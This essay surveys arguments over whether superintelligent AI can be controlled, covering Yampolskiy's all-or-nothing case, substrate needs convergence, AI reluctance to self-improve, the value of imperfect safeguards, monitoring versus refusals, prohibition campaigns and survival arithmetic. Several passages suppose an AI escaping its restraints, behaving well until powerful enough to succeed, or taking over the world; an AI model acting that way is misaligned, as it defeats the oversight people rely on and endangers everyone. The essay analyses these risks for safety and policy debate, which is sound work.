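Yampolskiy is right that humanity cannot be partly extinct, but an event with only two possible outcomes can still have any probability. A parachute either opens or fails to open, and people prefer one that opens 999 times in 1,000 to one that opens half the time. The two become equivalent only if the parachutist has to keep jumping forever. The all-or-nothing argument therefore depends mostly on how long the risk lasts, as Yampolskiy makes explicit in a later comparison.

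In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks Yampolskiy how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy answers that controlling a superintelligence is like building a "perpetual safety machine", by analogy with a perpetual motion machine. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever, get it right at the first attempt, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more.

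A perpetual motion machine would do work forever without taking in energy. Physicists reject every such design without looking for its flaw, because any of them would break the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody has found a comparable law about safety, and the theorems of computability do not provide one. The analogy also leaves out maintenance. Perpetual motion is impossible because the machine may take in nothing from outside, whereas people inspect and repair dams and aircraft for as long as they use them. The comparison holds only if people could not maintain a superintelligence, either because it would outgrow them or because they would have no chance to repair it after its first serious fault.

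### Why 99.99 percent and not 100

In a second interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asks about Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99.99 percent chance that AI causes human extinction within a hundred years. Yampolskiy says to "keep adding nines" because he keeps meeting people who expect extinction for reasons independent of his own, and each should add another nine.

He gives two reasons for stopping short of 100 percent. He could be wrong, since someone may find a mistake in one of his proofs or arguments. There is also a tiny chance that people will decide they are better off with advanced AI tools and never build a general superintelligence. Neither reason has anything to do with a safeguard that happens to hold. His figure thus measures how sure he is of his argument and of people's determination to build the machine, and it is not an estimate of how often a safeguard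 fails. That makes it consistent with the all-or-nothing argument, which would otherwise seem to require 100. (The 2016 paper did allow for luck: a superintelligence might turn out to be impossible to build, or might by chance be neutral towards humans.)

The nines are harder to defend. Each extra nine divides the chance of survival by ten, so a new reason would justify one only if it had a 90 percent chance of leading to extinction even when all of Yampolskiy's own reasons failed. Reasons collected from people who worry about AI are rarely that independent, because most of the reasons assume that somebody builds a superintelligence. One in 10,000 is also a very low estimate for the combined chance that a disputed argument is wrong or that people hold back from building a superintelligence. Yampolskiy tells the same host that he hopes the people who run the laboratories will hold back out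 of self-interest once they understand that they cannot win.

### A system that keeps changing

Yampolskiy grants that developers may control the next few models well. He still worries because the systems keep learning and encountering new environments and malicious users, and will eventually modify themselves. Test results apply only to the version tested, and the systems will keep changing after any test.

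The 2016 paper adds an analogy from religion. Many people are raised to see serving God as their highest purpose, and some of them later reason their way out of it. A superintelligence might likewise come to treat a built-in fondness for humans as a bias and remove it. The analogy shows that minds can lose a goal they were raised with. But many believers keep their faith through a lifetime of study, and an agent that values a goal has a reason to protect it when considering changes to itself.

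Even with endless change, the total risk could stay small forever if each version were safer than the one before by a large enough margin. A later section on accumulating risk explains why.

### One success against a perfect record

A defense that stops many attacks still fails if one gets through. Yampolskiy tells Fridman that people can keep up with dangerous systems for a while but not indefinitely, because the gap in intelligence becomes too great. He says that defenders have an "infinite" surface to cover, while attackers need only one weakness they can exploit.

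Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies today's AI, made the same point about cyberattacks at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. *Godfather of AI*, a CNN report by Egan, quotes him as saying that some people expect defenders to have more resources, but that "the attacker only needs to be successful once". He had just stressed that the future is very uncertain. He has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, far below 99.99, so he evidently does not think the asymmetry makes disaster nearly certain.

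It would do so if failed attempts cost the attacker nothing. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that after a failed attempt the defenders have a chance d of noticing it and stopping the attacker for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

p / (p + d(1 − p)).

If the defenders notice none of the failed attempts (d = 0), the result is 100 percent for any p above zero, however small, which is the all-or-nothing claim. If p is 1 percent and the defenders notice half of the failed attempts and act on them, the result falls to about 2 percent.

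The calculation makes some assumptions that favor the defenders. Stopping one system achieves little if its replacement behaves the same way, because the attempts then resume. A superintelligence might also wait until it was almost sure of success before trying anything, which would make p large at the only attempt that mattered.

The asymmetry counts against capability control more than against alignment, since an aligned system would not try to escape. Hinton makes a similar distinction. He doesn't believe people will keep control of superintelligent systems by outthinking them, and he wants developers, while humans are still in charge, to make the systems care more about people than about themselves.

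### No second attempt

Yampolskiy argues that the usual way of making technology safe is not available for superintelligence, because extinction cannot be corrected. Someone whose account is hacked can get a new password and a new credit card. Software companies can release an almost finished product to experienced users, who report what goes wrong. The 2016 paper argues that a superintelligence would allow only one test run.

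Fridman objects that it is a big leap from a chatbot that does something unintended to a system that kills billions. Yampolskiy answers that the systems have done little damage only because they weren't capable of more, and that the damage will grow with their abilities. He adds that developers have not made even current models safe for their level of capability, because people have managed to misuse every large language model he knows of.

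His answer both supports and weakens the all-or-nothing argument. If weak systems do limited damage, people survive those failures and can learn from them before a failure becomes final. The lessons may not apply to a superintelligence, though, since a method that works on a system less capable than its supervisors may work only because the system is less capable. Irreversibility makes a failure worse but not more likely, so it supports the all-or-nothing argument only when combined with a reason to expect a failure.

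### Machines selected for their own needs

Most of Yampolskiy's argument concerns a machine that escapes or turns against people. The philosopher Forrest Landry and his collaborator Remmelt Ellen argue that humanity would die out even if the first superintelligence meant well. They call the process that would cause this "substrate needs convergence", which is also the title of a series of posts on the theory. The substrate is the physical material on which a system runs, today mainly silicon chips. Their argument has five steps.

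1. The theory is about machinery that maintains and reproduces itself without human help. That means a whole automated economy, including its mines and chip factories, and not a single program on a server.
2. The parts of such a system vary, because it keeps learning and keeps replacing its hardware. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them to last or to multiply, and these become more common. Nobody has to intend this, including the machine.
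3. What suits machine parts harms living things. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, Roman Yen's summary of a dialogue by Landry, puts the reactions of carbon compounds between about −100 and 500 degrees Celsius and those of silicon compounds between 500 and 3,000. Machines also rust in the oxygen and water that people need.
4. The machine can correct only those changes that it detects and understands. Its sensors and models take in a small part of what its components do to the world, while selection acts on all of it.
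5. Over time the surroundings therefore change in the direction of what machines need, until people cannot live in them.

In Yen's summary, this becomes an all-or-nothing claim because living things could survive only behind a barrier separating them from the machine world, and only the machines would be strong enough to maintain it. The barrier would have to be perfect forever, because even a tiny, brief gap could let through a kind of machine that has no natural enemies and multiplies until it has used up everything alive. People could not trade with the machines for this protection. On Landry's account, people have only physical labour, intelligence and reproduction to offer, and machines would be better at the first two and have no use for the third.

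In this argument, a small breach is fatal because it grows, even if no hostile superintelligence is looking for weak points. But the argument works only if nobody fights the growth. Quarantine officers sometimes destroy an invasive pest before it spreads. Similarly, machines that wanted to protect people could pursue whatever had escaped, using technology as good as its own.

### Objections and replies

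A reader named Linda raised the most basic objection under Yen's summary, which was that it never discusses whether people could build an aligned AI. In her view, it shows that machines would gain nothing from keeping humans alive, which matters only if the machines don't already care about humans. She also thought that nobody expects an ecosystem of competing machines to be safe, so the interesting disagreement lies elsewhere. Landry replied that alignment depends on metabolism, the way an agent draws energy from its environment and uses it. He argued that two agents stay aligned only as far as their metabolisms are alike, and that the metabolisms of machines and people have very little in common.

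The reply is hard to accept as a general law, because museum conservators protect paintings, which have no metabolism. Landry also needs the claim that selection would eventually remove any concern for people from the machines, whatever they cared about at the start.

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), a summary that Ellen helped to edit, addresses that claim. Its writer takes no side on whether the theory is true, but grants for the sake of argument that the first superintelligence is aligned. Several participants in the discussion of the post agreed that the whole argument depends on its fifth premise, which is that a superintelligence would need more control to preserve its goals against evolutionary pressure than any system can have. The post does not prove this premise. When a reader asked for the proof, a defender of the theory replied that the argument takes long conversations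 to convey, and pointed to those conversations and to another summary.

One participant saw no reason why small errors should add up to a loss of control. Flawed people still run some complicated systems with very few failures. They can operate well below their limits and use the spare resources for backups, so that errors cancel out, and a more intelligent system ought to be better at this. A defender conceded that engineers can correct errors very reliably at the level of single bits, and that backups work well in aircraft, but replied that aircraft software does not constantly rewrite itself. The defender added that a more intelligent system has more components, and the number of ways they can interact grows much faster than the number of components.

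Another reply used the example of the Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight. Boeing and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented this, and two earlier crashes of the same model had given them strong reason to be careful. According to this reply, such disasters happen because the people in charge overlook a factor that later proves vital, and with a superintelligence nearly all the relevant factors would be unknown. The example shows that control can fail, but not that failures must accumulate, and the defender who gave it accepts that more intelligence usually improves control. The fifth premise is much stronger than the example supports, because it covers every possible system.

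Another reader thought the theory requires an "incompetent superintelligence", one that fails at its own goals because it puts too little effort into watching for harmful changes. The summary's writer accepted the description but not the implied criticism, arguing that no amount of effort is enough if the task is impossible. The reader also suspected that any proof would rely on infinite time, which the writer denied. Landry has estimated the time needed at less than 500 years.

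A further exchange concerned a story in which a werewolf bites a villager who loves his neighbours. He learns that he will kill them all at the next full moon, and he would kill himself first. Similarly, if selection must corrupt every superintelligence, an aligned one would work this out and shut itself down, perhaps after making sure that nobody built another. A defender replied that a machine which discovered that it could not stay aligned might simply stop caring and pursue something else. This reply withdraws the summary's concession that the machine begins by caring about people. The story does not refute the theory, however. A shutdown would leave humanity alive but without the benefits of a superintelligence, and Ellen and Landry already conclude that people should not build one.

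Selection also requires differences that pass from one generation of parts to the next, and a system that checked every new part against a fixed design would produce few of them. The theory is therefore more plausible for many competing systems that learn without restriction than for one system that carefully limits its own changes. It is an open question whether such a system could stay useful, but without a proof of the fifth premise there is no good reason to think it couldn't.

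### The AI's own control problem

If no mind can control a greater one, then an AI couldn't control a more capable AI either. An AI that could build a more capable successor would be in the same position as people are now, and would have the same reason not to build it.

The economist Joshua Gans examined this in a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He starts from a "jungle economy", which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described in 2007. Nobody trades in the jungle, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. Gans adds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. To get all the world's resources for this, it could switch on a second AI that specialises in accumulating power.

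In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Gans gives three conditions under which switching on an AI creates a control problem. The new AI has different interests from the agent that switches it on, it is stronger than that agent, and it has a use for more resources than that agent and everyone weaker hold. If these conditions threaten people, they also threaten the paperclip AI, which could lose its resources to an AI it switches on. So it leaves the second AI off, and the catastrophe does not happen. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a column for general readers, Gans (2018) wrote, "Our control problem is the AI's control problem too." Gans claims this result only for certain ways AIs might improve themselves.

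*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), by Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, extends the argument from successors to self-modification. Salib argues that an AI that makes itself more capable may end up with different goals, which the new version would want to keep. This gives the AI an incentive not to improve itself, which he thinks should lower estimates of existential risk. He still thinks careful regulation is needed, because an AI that never improved itself could deceive people, break into computers or control weapons, and might do harm on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic.

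The argument creates a difficulty for the all-or-nothing position, whose hardest case is a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. If a greater mind can't be controlled, any AI that cares about its goals has a strong reason to stop improving itself before it creates one. If the AI can find a safe way to continue, the control problem has at least one solution, and the claim that it is unsolvable in principle is wrong.

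Neither possibility necessarily protects people, because the AI may have methods that they lack. Gans observes that humans face a control problem because they cannot describe what they want and program it into a machine. An AI whose goal was an explicit piece of code could copy that code exactly. It could also become more capable without changing its goals by running on faster hardware. A present-day neural network could copy itself whole, but it could not identify which of its settings encode its goals and transfer those goals to a better design. Salib makes an exception for an AI that has solved interpretability, the problem of working out what a network's internal settings do. Such an AI could monitor the relevant settings and stop improving itself before its goals changed.

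On a Lawfare podcast, Salib says that the danger is lower if AIs understand the risk of self-improvement before they can improve themselves. If the ability comes first, an AI may change itself without seeing any reason to hesitate. An AI that did not mind losing its goals would also have no reason to hesitate. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect AIs to improve themselves whenever they can, because, as they argue in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, greater intelligence helps with almost any aim.

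An AI's reluctance may also make little difference, since the decision may not be its own. A participant in the forum thread *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively ...* predicts that once AIs can improve AI, their makers will have them do it, and thinks this has in some ways begun. The same participant expects an AI to become able to take over the world before it can build a successor that shares its values, in which case it would not need a successor. People also have Gans's reason to hold back, yet companies are building more capable systems, partly because each expects its rivals to. An AI with rivals could make the same choice.

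## The case that partial safety is worth having, and the case that it does harm

People who agree that control of a superintelligence will never be certain can still disagree about whether to work on imperfect safeguards. Some think any reduction in risk is worth having. Others think safeguards do harm because they encourage people to build a machine they otherwise wouldn't, or to make an existing one more powerful before it fails.

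### What a smaller risk is worth

The case for partial safety uses expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone alive, about eight billion people. A safeguard that makes it one percentage point less likely saves 80 million lives in expectation. This gain doesn't depend on the starting risk, so reducing the risk from 90 percent to 89 is worth as much as reducing it from 1 percent to zero.

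Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, rejects this reasoning in the Scientific American opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He thinks a superintelligence will exploit any hole in its restraints, so people cannot accept solutions that only probably work. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that how good is "good enough" depends on how the technology develops. Yampolskiy also disagreed with Hunt, even though he has written that there is no such thing as partial safety. He told Hunt that research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1 percent to maybe 2 percent. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

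In both Yampolskiy's and Hunt's figures, safety research doubles the chance of success. But if eight billion lives depend on success, the research saves an expected 80 million lives by Yampolskiy's figures and less than a hundredth of one life by Hunt's. They disagree about how much safety research can achieve, which neither of them measured.

A safeguard can also be worth having even if it only postpones a catastrophe. If everyone would otherwise die in ten years, a delay of another 30 gives billions of people decades of life. It also gives researchers time to find better safeguards and governments time to agree on rules. Haider, who thinks complete control is impossible, therefore draws the opposite conclusion to Hunt's and wants to spend money and computing power on detecting and correcting bad behaviour early. But a delay is worth less if AI keeps becoming more powerful in the meantime,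 and such a delay could even do harm.

### Alarms and rival superintelligences

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was also working at OpenAI, defended imperfect safeguards in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He doesn't think AI will become safe on its own. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut the death rate per kilometre roughly a hundredfold, and Barak doubts that AI developers have 50 years. He wants them to spend a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power on safety throughout. For high-stakes uses, he wants AI systems to follow their specifications as reliably as the task requires, and he admits that nobody knows how to do this yet.

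Barak argues that detection matters more than prevention. He quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who used to say that an alarm protects a house from burglars better than a lock does. Much current work on AI safety focuses on prevention, such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Someone planning a biological attack won't give up after a refusal, and may find the information elsewhere. Refusals also hurt innocent users. Barak's example is a biology question that 90 percent of people ask for good reasons and 10 percent for bad ones. A company that investigates suspicious use has a chance of finding the attacker without refusing everyone else.

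Detection also changes an attacker's odds, because he has to get past refusals only once but must go unnoticed at every query. For example, if he needs 100 queries and each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing him, his chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. A flag doesn't block the user, so the company can raise one on weak suspicion. Doing so takes investigators' time and, as Barak acknowledges, reduces privacy somewhat.

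An alarm is useful only while somebody can still respond. It therefore works well against people whose plans take time, but less well against a superintelligence that could do irreversible harm in a single step.

Barak also argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. He compares it to North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs by the estimate he cites and might have ruled the world with those weapons 200 years ago. Today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. The damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. Barak concludes that aligned superintelligences can hold unaligned ones in check if they have far more computing power, much as police forces hold criminals in check by outspending them. He adds that very large attacks may be disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people in one attack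 is harder than killing as many in several small ones. But he concedes that a superintelligence with no rivals would doom humanity if that were its goal.

In a reply to critics of their work on AI risk, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue against comparing AI to hostile states. States deter one another because they are roughly equal in power, and people could not deter machines vastly more powerful than themselves. In Barak's scenario, however, other machines deter the hostile ones. The three philosophers also consider this possibility, using a simple model. Suppose a superintelligence has a 40 percent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 40 percent chance of survival. If there are many, about 40 percent of them are aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, the aligned ones secure about 40 percent of the world's resources and humanity survives.

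The three philosophers point out that this argument fails if the machines fight, if the unaligned ones can easily destroy humanity anyway, or if making machines safe leaves the aligned ones weaker. The argument also assumes that the machines differ, but if every company uses the same flawed training method, all their machines may be unaligned. This would be a kind of common-cause failure, discussed in the later section on combining safeguards.

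### The doomed climber

Two of these philosophers had already attacked partial safety much more directly. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025), published in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that safety measures can do more harm than good.

Suppose a rock climber is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. She may break some bones if she falls from four feet, but she will die if she falls from much higher, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk. Similarly, if an AI system is becoming more powerful and will certainly fail at some point, a safeguard that postpones the failure means the system will be more powerful when it fails.

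The argument has four premises.

1. Certain failure: AI will have a safety failure, which the paper defines as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse: the greater AI's expected power at its first failure, the worse the expected result for the world.
3. Comparison: safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Common decency: nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

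It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The second and third premises concern averages, so they allow for luck. A climber might fall from high up onto a pillow, or from low down onto a spike, but higher falls are worse on average. The argument does not count against most ordinary precautions, because locking a front door does not make burglars more powerful and sterilising a scalpel does not make it more dangerous later.

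### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, each of which has some force.

Optimists, who deny that failure is certain, have to claim that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Making disasters rarer isn't enough, because rarer disasters also come later, when AI is more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can improve that fast, two of which are "bottlenecking" and the "perfection barrier". Bottlenecking means that safeguards depend on regulators, programmers and devices such as power switches, all of which have limited reliability. The perfection barrier means that each further improvement in safety takes more precision than the last, while causing harm takes none. Similarly, hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye.

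The third reason, "equilibrium fluctuation", applies even if more powerful AI also produces better safeguards. If AI's powers to protect and to harm grow at the same rate, one will still sometimes get ahead of the other by chance. The power to protect may usually be greater, but a brief reversal will do more damage later, when both powers have grown.

These are good reasons to expect safety to be difficult, but they don't make failure certain. A system can be more reliable than its parts if the parts can back each other up. Aviation also relies on fallible people, and it has become extremely reliable, though at a narrower task. Random reversals make eventual disaster certain only if they keep happening and don't become small or rare fast enough.

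Mitigators accept that failure is certain but try to limit the damage, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same fallible people would have to install the net. They also think harm is harder to undo than to prevent. Anyone can make ripples in a pond with a stone, but stopping them takes very precise action, and nobody can bring back the dead. They add that chance fluctuations can leave the net too weak when it is needed.

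Mitigation may also change the timing of failures. If it makes early and late failures both more likely, the average harm can rise even if the average date stays the same. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 10 causes 100 units of harm, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 causes (25 + 225)/2 = 125 on average.

Cappelen and colleagues concede that fixing handles to the rock might be a great idea. The climber would get higher, but she could also grab a handle as she fell, so she could end up with milder injuries despite falling from higher up. Many AI safeguards resemble handles more than chalk. Monitoring of the kind Barak recommends, for example, can prevent some attacks and cut others short.

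Holists accept that safeguards make the first failure worse, but they also consider everything that happens afterwards. Some expect people to learn more from a serious failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safeguards make the first failure worse, they will make every later one worse too, and that institutions learn too slowly to keep up with AI. Others expect the benefits of AI to outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues call this a gamble, because an AI able to cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

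A third kind of holist thinks a catastrophe is coming whatever people do. In the paper's example, a terrorist will destroy a village, then a town and then a city, and people can save only the village. Saving it makes the terrorist's first attack bigger, because the first target is now the town, but it is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure of an AI catastrophe, because a superintelligence might ignore people as people mostly ignore ants. They also suggest that preventing small accidents could make the catastrophe come sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more funding.

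The village example damages the argument more than they allow. It shows that a worse first failure does not always mean a worse world, and the second premise is that it does on average. The uncertainty they appeal to in their reply also makes it harder to insist that failure is certain, although a failure that kills 10,000 people is much more likely than the end of humanity.

### When the argument works

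The case that partial safety does harm depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose that without safeguards an AI will certainly cause an accident that kills 100,000 people. With safeguards, there is a 40 percent chance that the accident never happens, but if it does, it will come later and kill 150,000. The expected number of deaths with safeguards is 90,000, so they are worth having. They would do harm only if the chance of avoiding the accident were less than a third.

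Cappelen and colleagues could reply that the later accident might be far worse. If it would kill all eight billion people, safeguards would need about a 99.999 percent chance of preventing it to be better than the early accident. This shows that their argument can hold even if safeguards are not certain to fail, provided harm grows fast enough. But the answer then depends on how fast harm grows and how well safeguards work, so the four premises alone no longer settle the question.

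The reply also assumes that the early accident prevents the later one. If the climber breaks an ankle, recovers and climbs again without chalk, she may still die on a later climb. Refusing her the chalk helps only if the small fall makes her stop or become more careful.

The argument also works only if the potential harm keeps growing. A climber who is already 300 feet up will die if she falls, so chalk can only prolong her life. Similarly, if a superintelligence's first failure would kill everyone even without safeguards, postponing it cannot increase the number of deaths. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a maximum level of harm, the argument applies only until a failure might reach it. They doubt that there is one, because an AI could enslave people and torture them for ever. That is possible, but for anyone who mainly fears extinction, the argument applies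 only to weaker AI systems whose failures people could survive. The premise that failure is certain comes from the all-or-nothing argument, but on that argument a superintelligence's first failure is also final, which favours delaying the failure once such a machine exists.

### Accidents as warnings

The climber argument is therefore most plausible where a small accident would persuade people to stop. *AI Survival Stories*, a later paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, develops this idea, and philosophers have published replies to it in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. One way for humanity to survive is to ban research into more capable AI, but governments may not agree to a ban until something frightening happens. Safety work might make a ban less likely by preventing accidents.

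Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, find this plausible. They add that training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety, arguably made chatbots useful enough to sell. But they doubt it is permissible to let serious accidents happen for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also doubt that accidents would work as warnings. A company could dismiss a small one as a technical fault, and a very large one might come too late. An AI that meant harm might give no warning, behaving well until it was powerful enough to succeed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing accidents, only working hard for a ban after an accident.

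That is easier to defend, but it is compatible with trying to prevent accidents. Campaigners can prepare for the political moment after an accident while engineers try to prevent one.

When someone posted the climber paper's abstract on the forum LessWrong under the title *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon*, one reader objected that it overlooks the main safety measure proposed by people such as Yudkowsky, which is to stop building more powerful AI. Stopping is more like persuading the climber to come down than giving her chalk. Another reader admitted that the paper's criticism applied to his own proposed alignment methods, but said that companies seem to be rushing ahead even without a promising method. If he is right, the third premise is weak, because safeguards make little difference to how powerful the companies let AI become.

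### Safeguards that encourage building

Safeguards could still do harm by persuading someone to build a superintelligence. Hunt argues in Scientific American that efforts to make AI safer enable irresponsible development, because they let people assume that somebody will find the solutions in time. A simple calculation shows when he would be right.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent if someone builds a superintelligence without safeguards, 40 percent if they build it with safeguards, and 1 percent if nobody builds it. Anyone who is going to build it should use the safeguards. But suppose the safeguards also reassure investors and governments, and so raise the chance that someone builds it from 50 to 70 percent. The total risk is then

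- without safeguards: 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.01 = 25.5 percent
- with safeguards: 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 28.3 percent.

The safeguards make the machine safer but increase the total risk, because they also make it more likely to be built. If the chance of building it had stayed at 50 percent, they would have reduced the total risk to 20.5 percent. They increase the total risk once they raise the chance of building it above about 63 percent.

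More generally, let c be the risk if someone builds the machine without safeguards, c′ the risk if they build it with them, and n the risk if nobody builds it. Safeguards reduce the total risk as long as they multiply the chance of building by less than

(c − n) / (c′ − n),

which is 0.49/0.39, or about 1.26, in the example. Someone who thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that anyone will build a superintelligence should therefore worry if safeguards would raise it to 13 percent. But someone who thinks the chance is already 80 percent can support them without hesitation. Even if they made building certain, the total risk would be 40 percent, slightly less than it was before.

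The quality of the safeguards matters just as much. Safeguards that cut the risk from 50 to 5 percent would be worth having even if they made building certain. Weak safeguards that look strong are the most dangerous, because they reassure people without protecting them. Yampolskiy guesses that research might raise the chance of success from 1 to 2 percent. If so, and with the same 1 percent risk if nobody builds, the research would do harm if it raised the chance of building by even one point, from 50 to 51 percent.

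Nobody has measured how much safeguards encourage developers to build AI, and safeguards may even discourage the most reckless development. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to be safe. The higher the tax, the more likely they are to skip the safeguards and build anyway. The paper gives the example of a proposal to build only AI that is no more capable than the systems of 2010. Such AI could not cause a catastrophe, but many developers would ignore the proposal because better systems have such large benefits. Safeguards that require developers to give up little may therefore lead some to build safely who would otherwise have built without safeguards.

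The risk of not building a superintelligence is also open to dispute. An essay in Persuasion opposing a ban on superintelligence argues that AI could help people make vaccines against new viruses or prevent an asteroid strike, so a ban might take away tools that humanity needs to survive. If the risk without a superintelligence were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the break-even chance of building in the example would rise only from 63 to 67 percent, because building would still be much more dangerous than not building. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence would reduce the overall risk would also object to the example's other figures.

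### The Superintelligence Statement

These different expectations help explain a split over policy. People who think governments can still stop anyone from building a superintelligence have reason to put a ban first and to distrust safeguards that might weaken support for a ban, while those who expect someone to build one anyway have reason to make it as safe as they can.

The best-known demand for prohibition is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The first signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, along with Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon. The computer scientist Stuart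 Russell also signed. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, he described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

Russell's reading fits the text, which does not require certainty. Scientists could agree that a superintelligence would be safe while accepting a very small risk. Someone who believes control is impossible could also sign it, but would expect the ban to be permanent.

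The Statement had more than 50,000 signatures soon after its release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Future of Life Institute has counted at least 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64 percent agreed with the Statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, issued by a wider coalition in March 2026, repeats both of the Statement's conditions, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

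The Statement has no legal force, but some lawmakers want similar rules. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain. In late September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in Congress to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The House version, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), would stop companies from training advanced systems until the department had enough staff and safety rules in place. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both bills were still in committee in early November.

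Some campaigners don't want to wait for a consensus or another accident. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act before the next warning shot. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, asks governments to make companies limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, until research has made it safe. He also wants investment in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China. Such an agreement would make superintelligence less likely to be built, while most safeguards only make it less dangerous.

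The AI companies and the US government have so far chosen safeguards. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal oversight teams, admit outside assessors and report to a board committee. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that these commitments are voluntary and hardly go beyond the companies' earlier promises. It suggests that the most important part may be a provision for regular meetings on safety standards, which could let companies coordinate without breaking competition law.

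The two approaches can be combined. In the invented example, a prohibition that cut the chance of building superintelligence to 30 percent would leave a total risk of 15.7 percent without safeguards and 12.7 percent with them. Hinton and Bengio support both approaches. A year after signing the Statement, they joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks, as *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports. The scientists want developers to isolate such systems from outside networks at first and to adopt strict standards immediately, while governments work on formal oversight.

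## Whether small risks add up to certain failure

According to the all-or-nothing argument, a superintelligence that might fail becomes certain to fail given enough time. That means a much longer period than the next few decades, which arguments about bans and safeguards mostly concern. Whether failure becomes certain depends on how the yearly risk of failure changes over time.

### The chance of surviving many periods

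Let h₁ be the hazard in the first period, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on. People get through the first period with probability 1 − h₁. To get through two periods they have to survive the first and then the second, which has probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂). After n periods, the chance that no irreversible failure has happened is

S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

A period can be a year, a single decision or a new version of a system. The periods don't have to be independent, because each period's hazard is the chance of failure in that period given that there was no failure before it.

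If the hazard is 1 percent in every period, the chance of survival is 99 percent after one period, about 37 percent after 100 and about 0.004 percent after 1,000, and it keeps falling toward zero. A smaller constant hazard only delays this. At one in a million per period, the chance falls to about 37 percent after a million periods. This is the arithmetic behind Yampolskiy's "perpetual safety machine", and if the hazard is constant, eventual failure is certain.

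A computer can also get through many periods quickly. If a machine makes a billion decisions a second and gets one in a billion wrong, it makes about one error a second, but most errors are not irreversible failures. If only one error in a billion were irreversible, the machine would average one such failure every 32 years. Keeping the risk to 1 percent over a century would require the chance of irreversible failure per decision to be about 3 in 10²¹. That figure is correct only if each decision carries a new, independent risk, which is often not the case. For example, repeating a multiplication that a calculator gets right adds no risk except from faulty hardware.

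The essay *Survivorship curves and existential risk* separates how often disasters happen from how bad they are. If disasters strike at a rate λ and each has a probability p of killing everyone, the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−pλt). Suppose an AI system escapes its restraints once every ten years on average, and people fail to recover from one escape in 100. The risk of extinction is then about 0.1 percent a year, and the chance of surviving a century is about 90 percent. Halving either the number of escapes or the share that people fail to recover from would raise that chance to 95 percent.

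### Certain in the end, but when?

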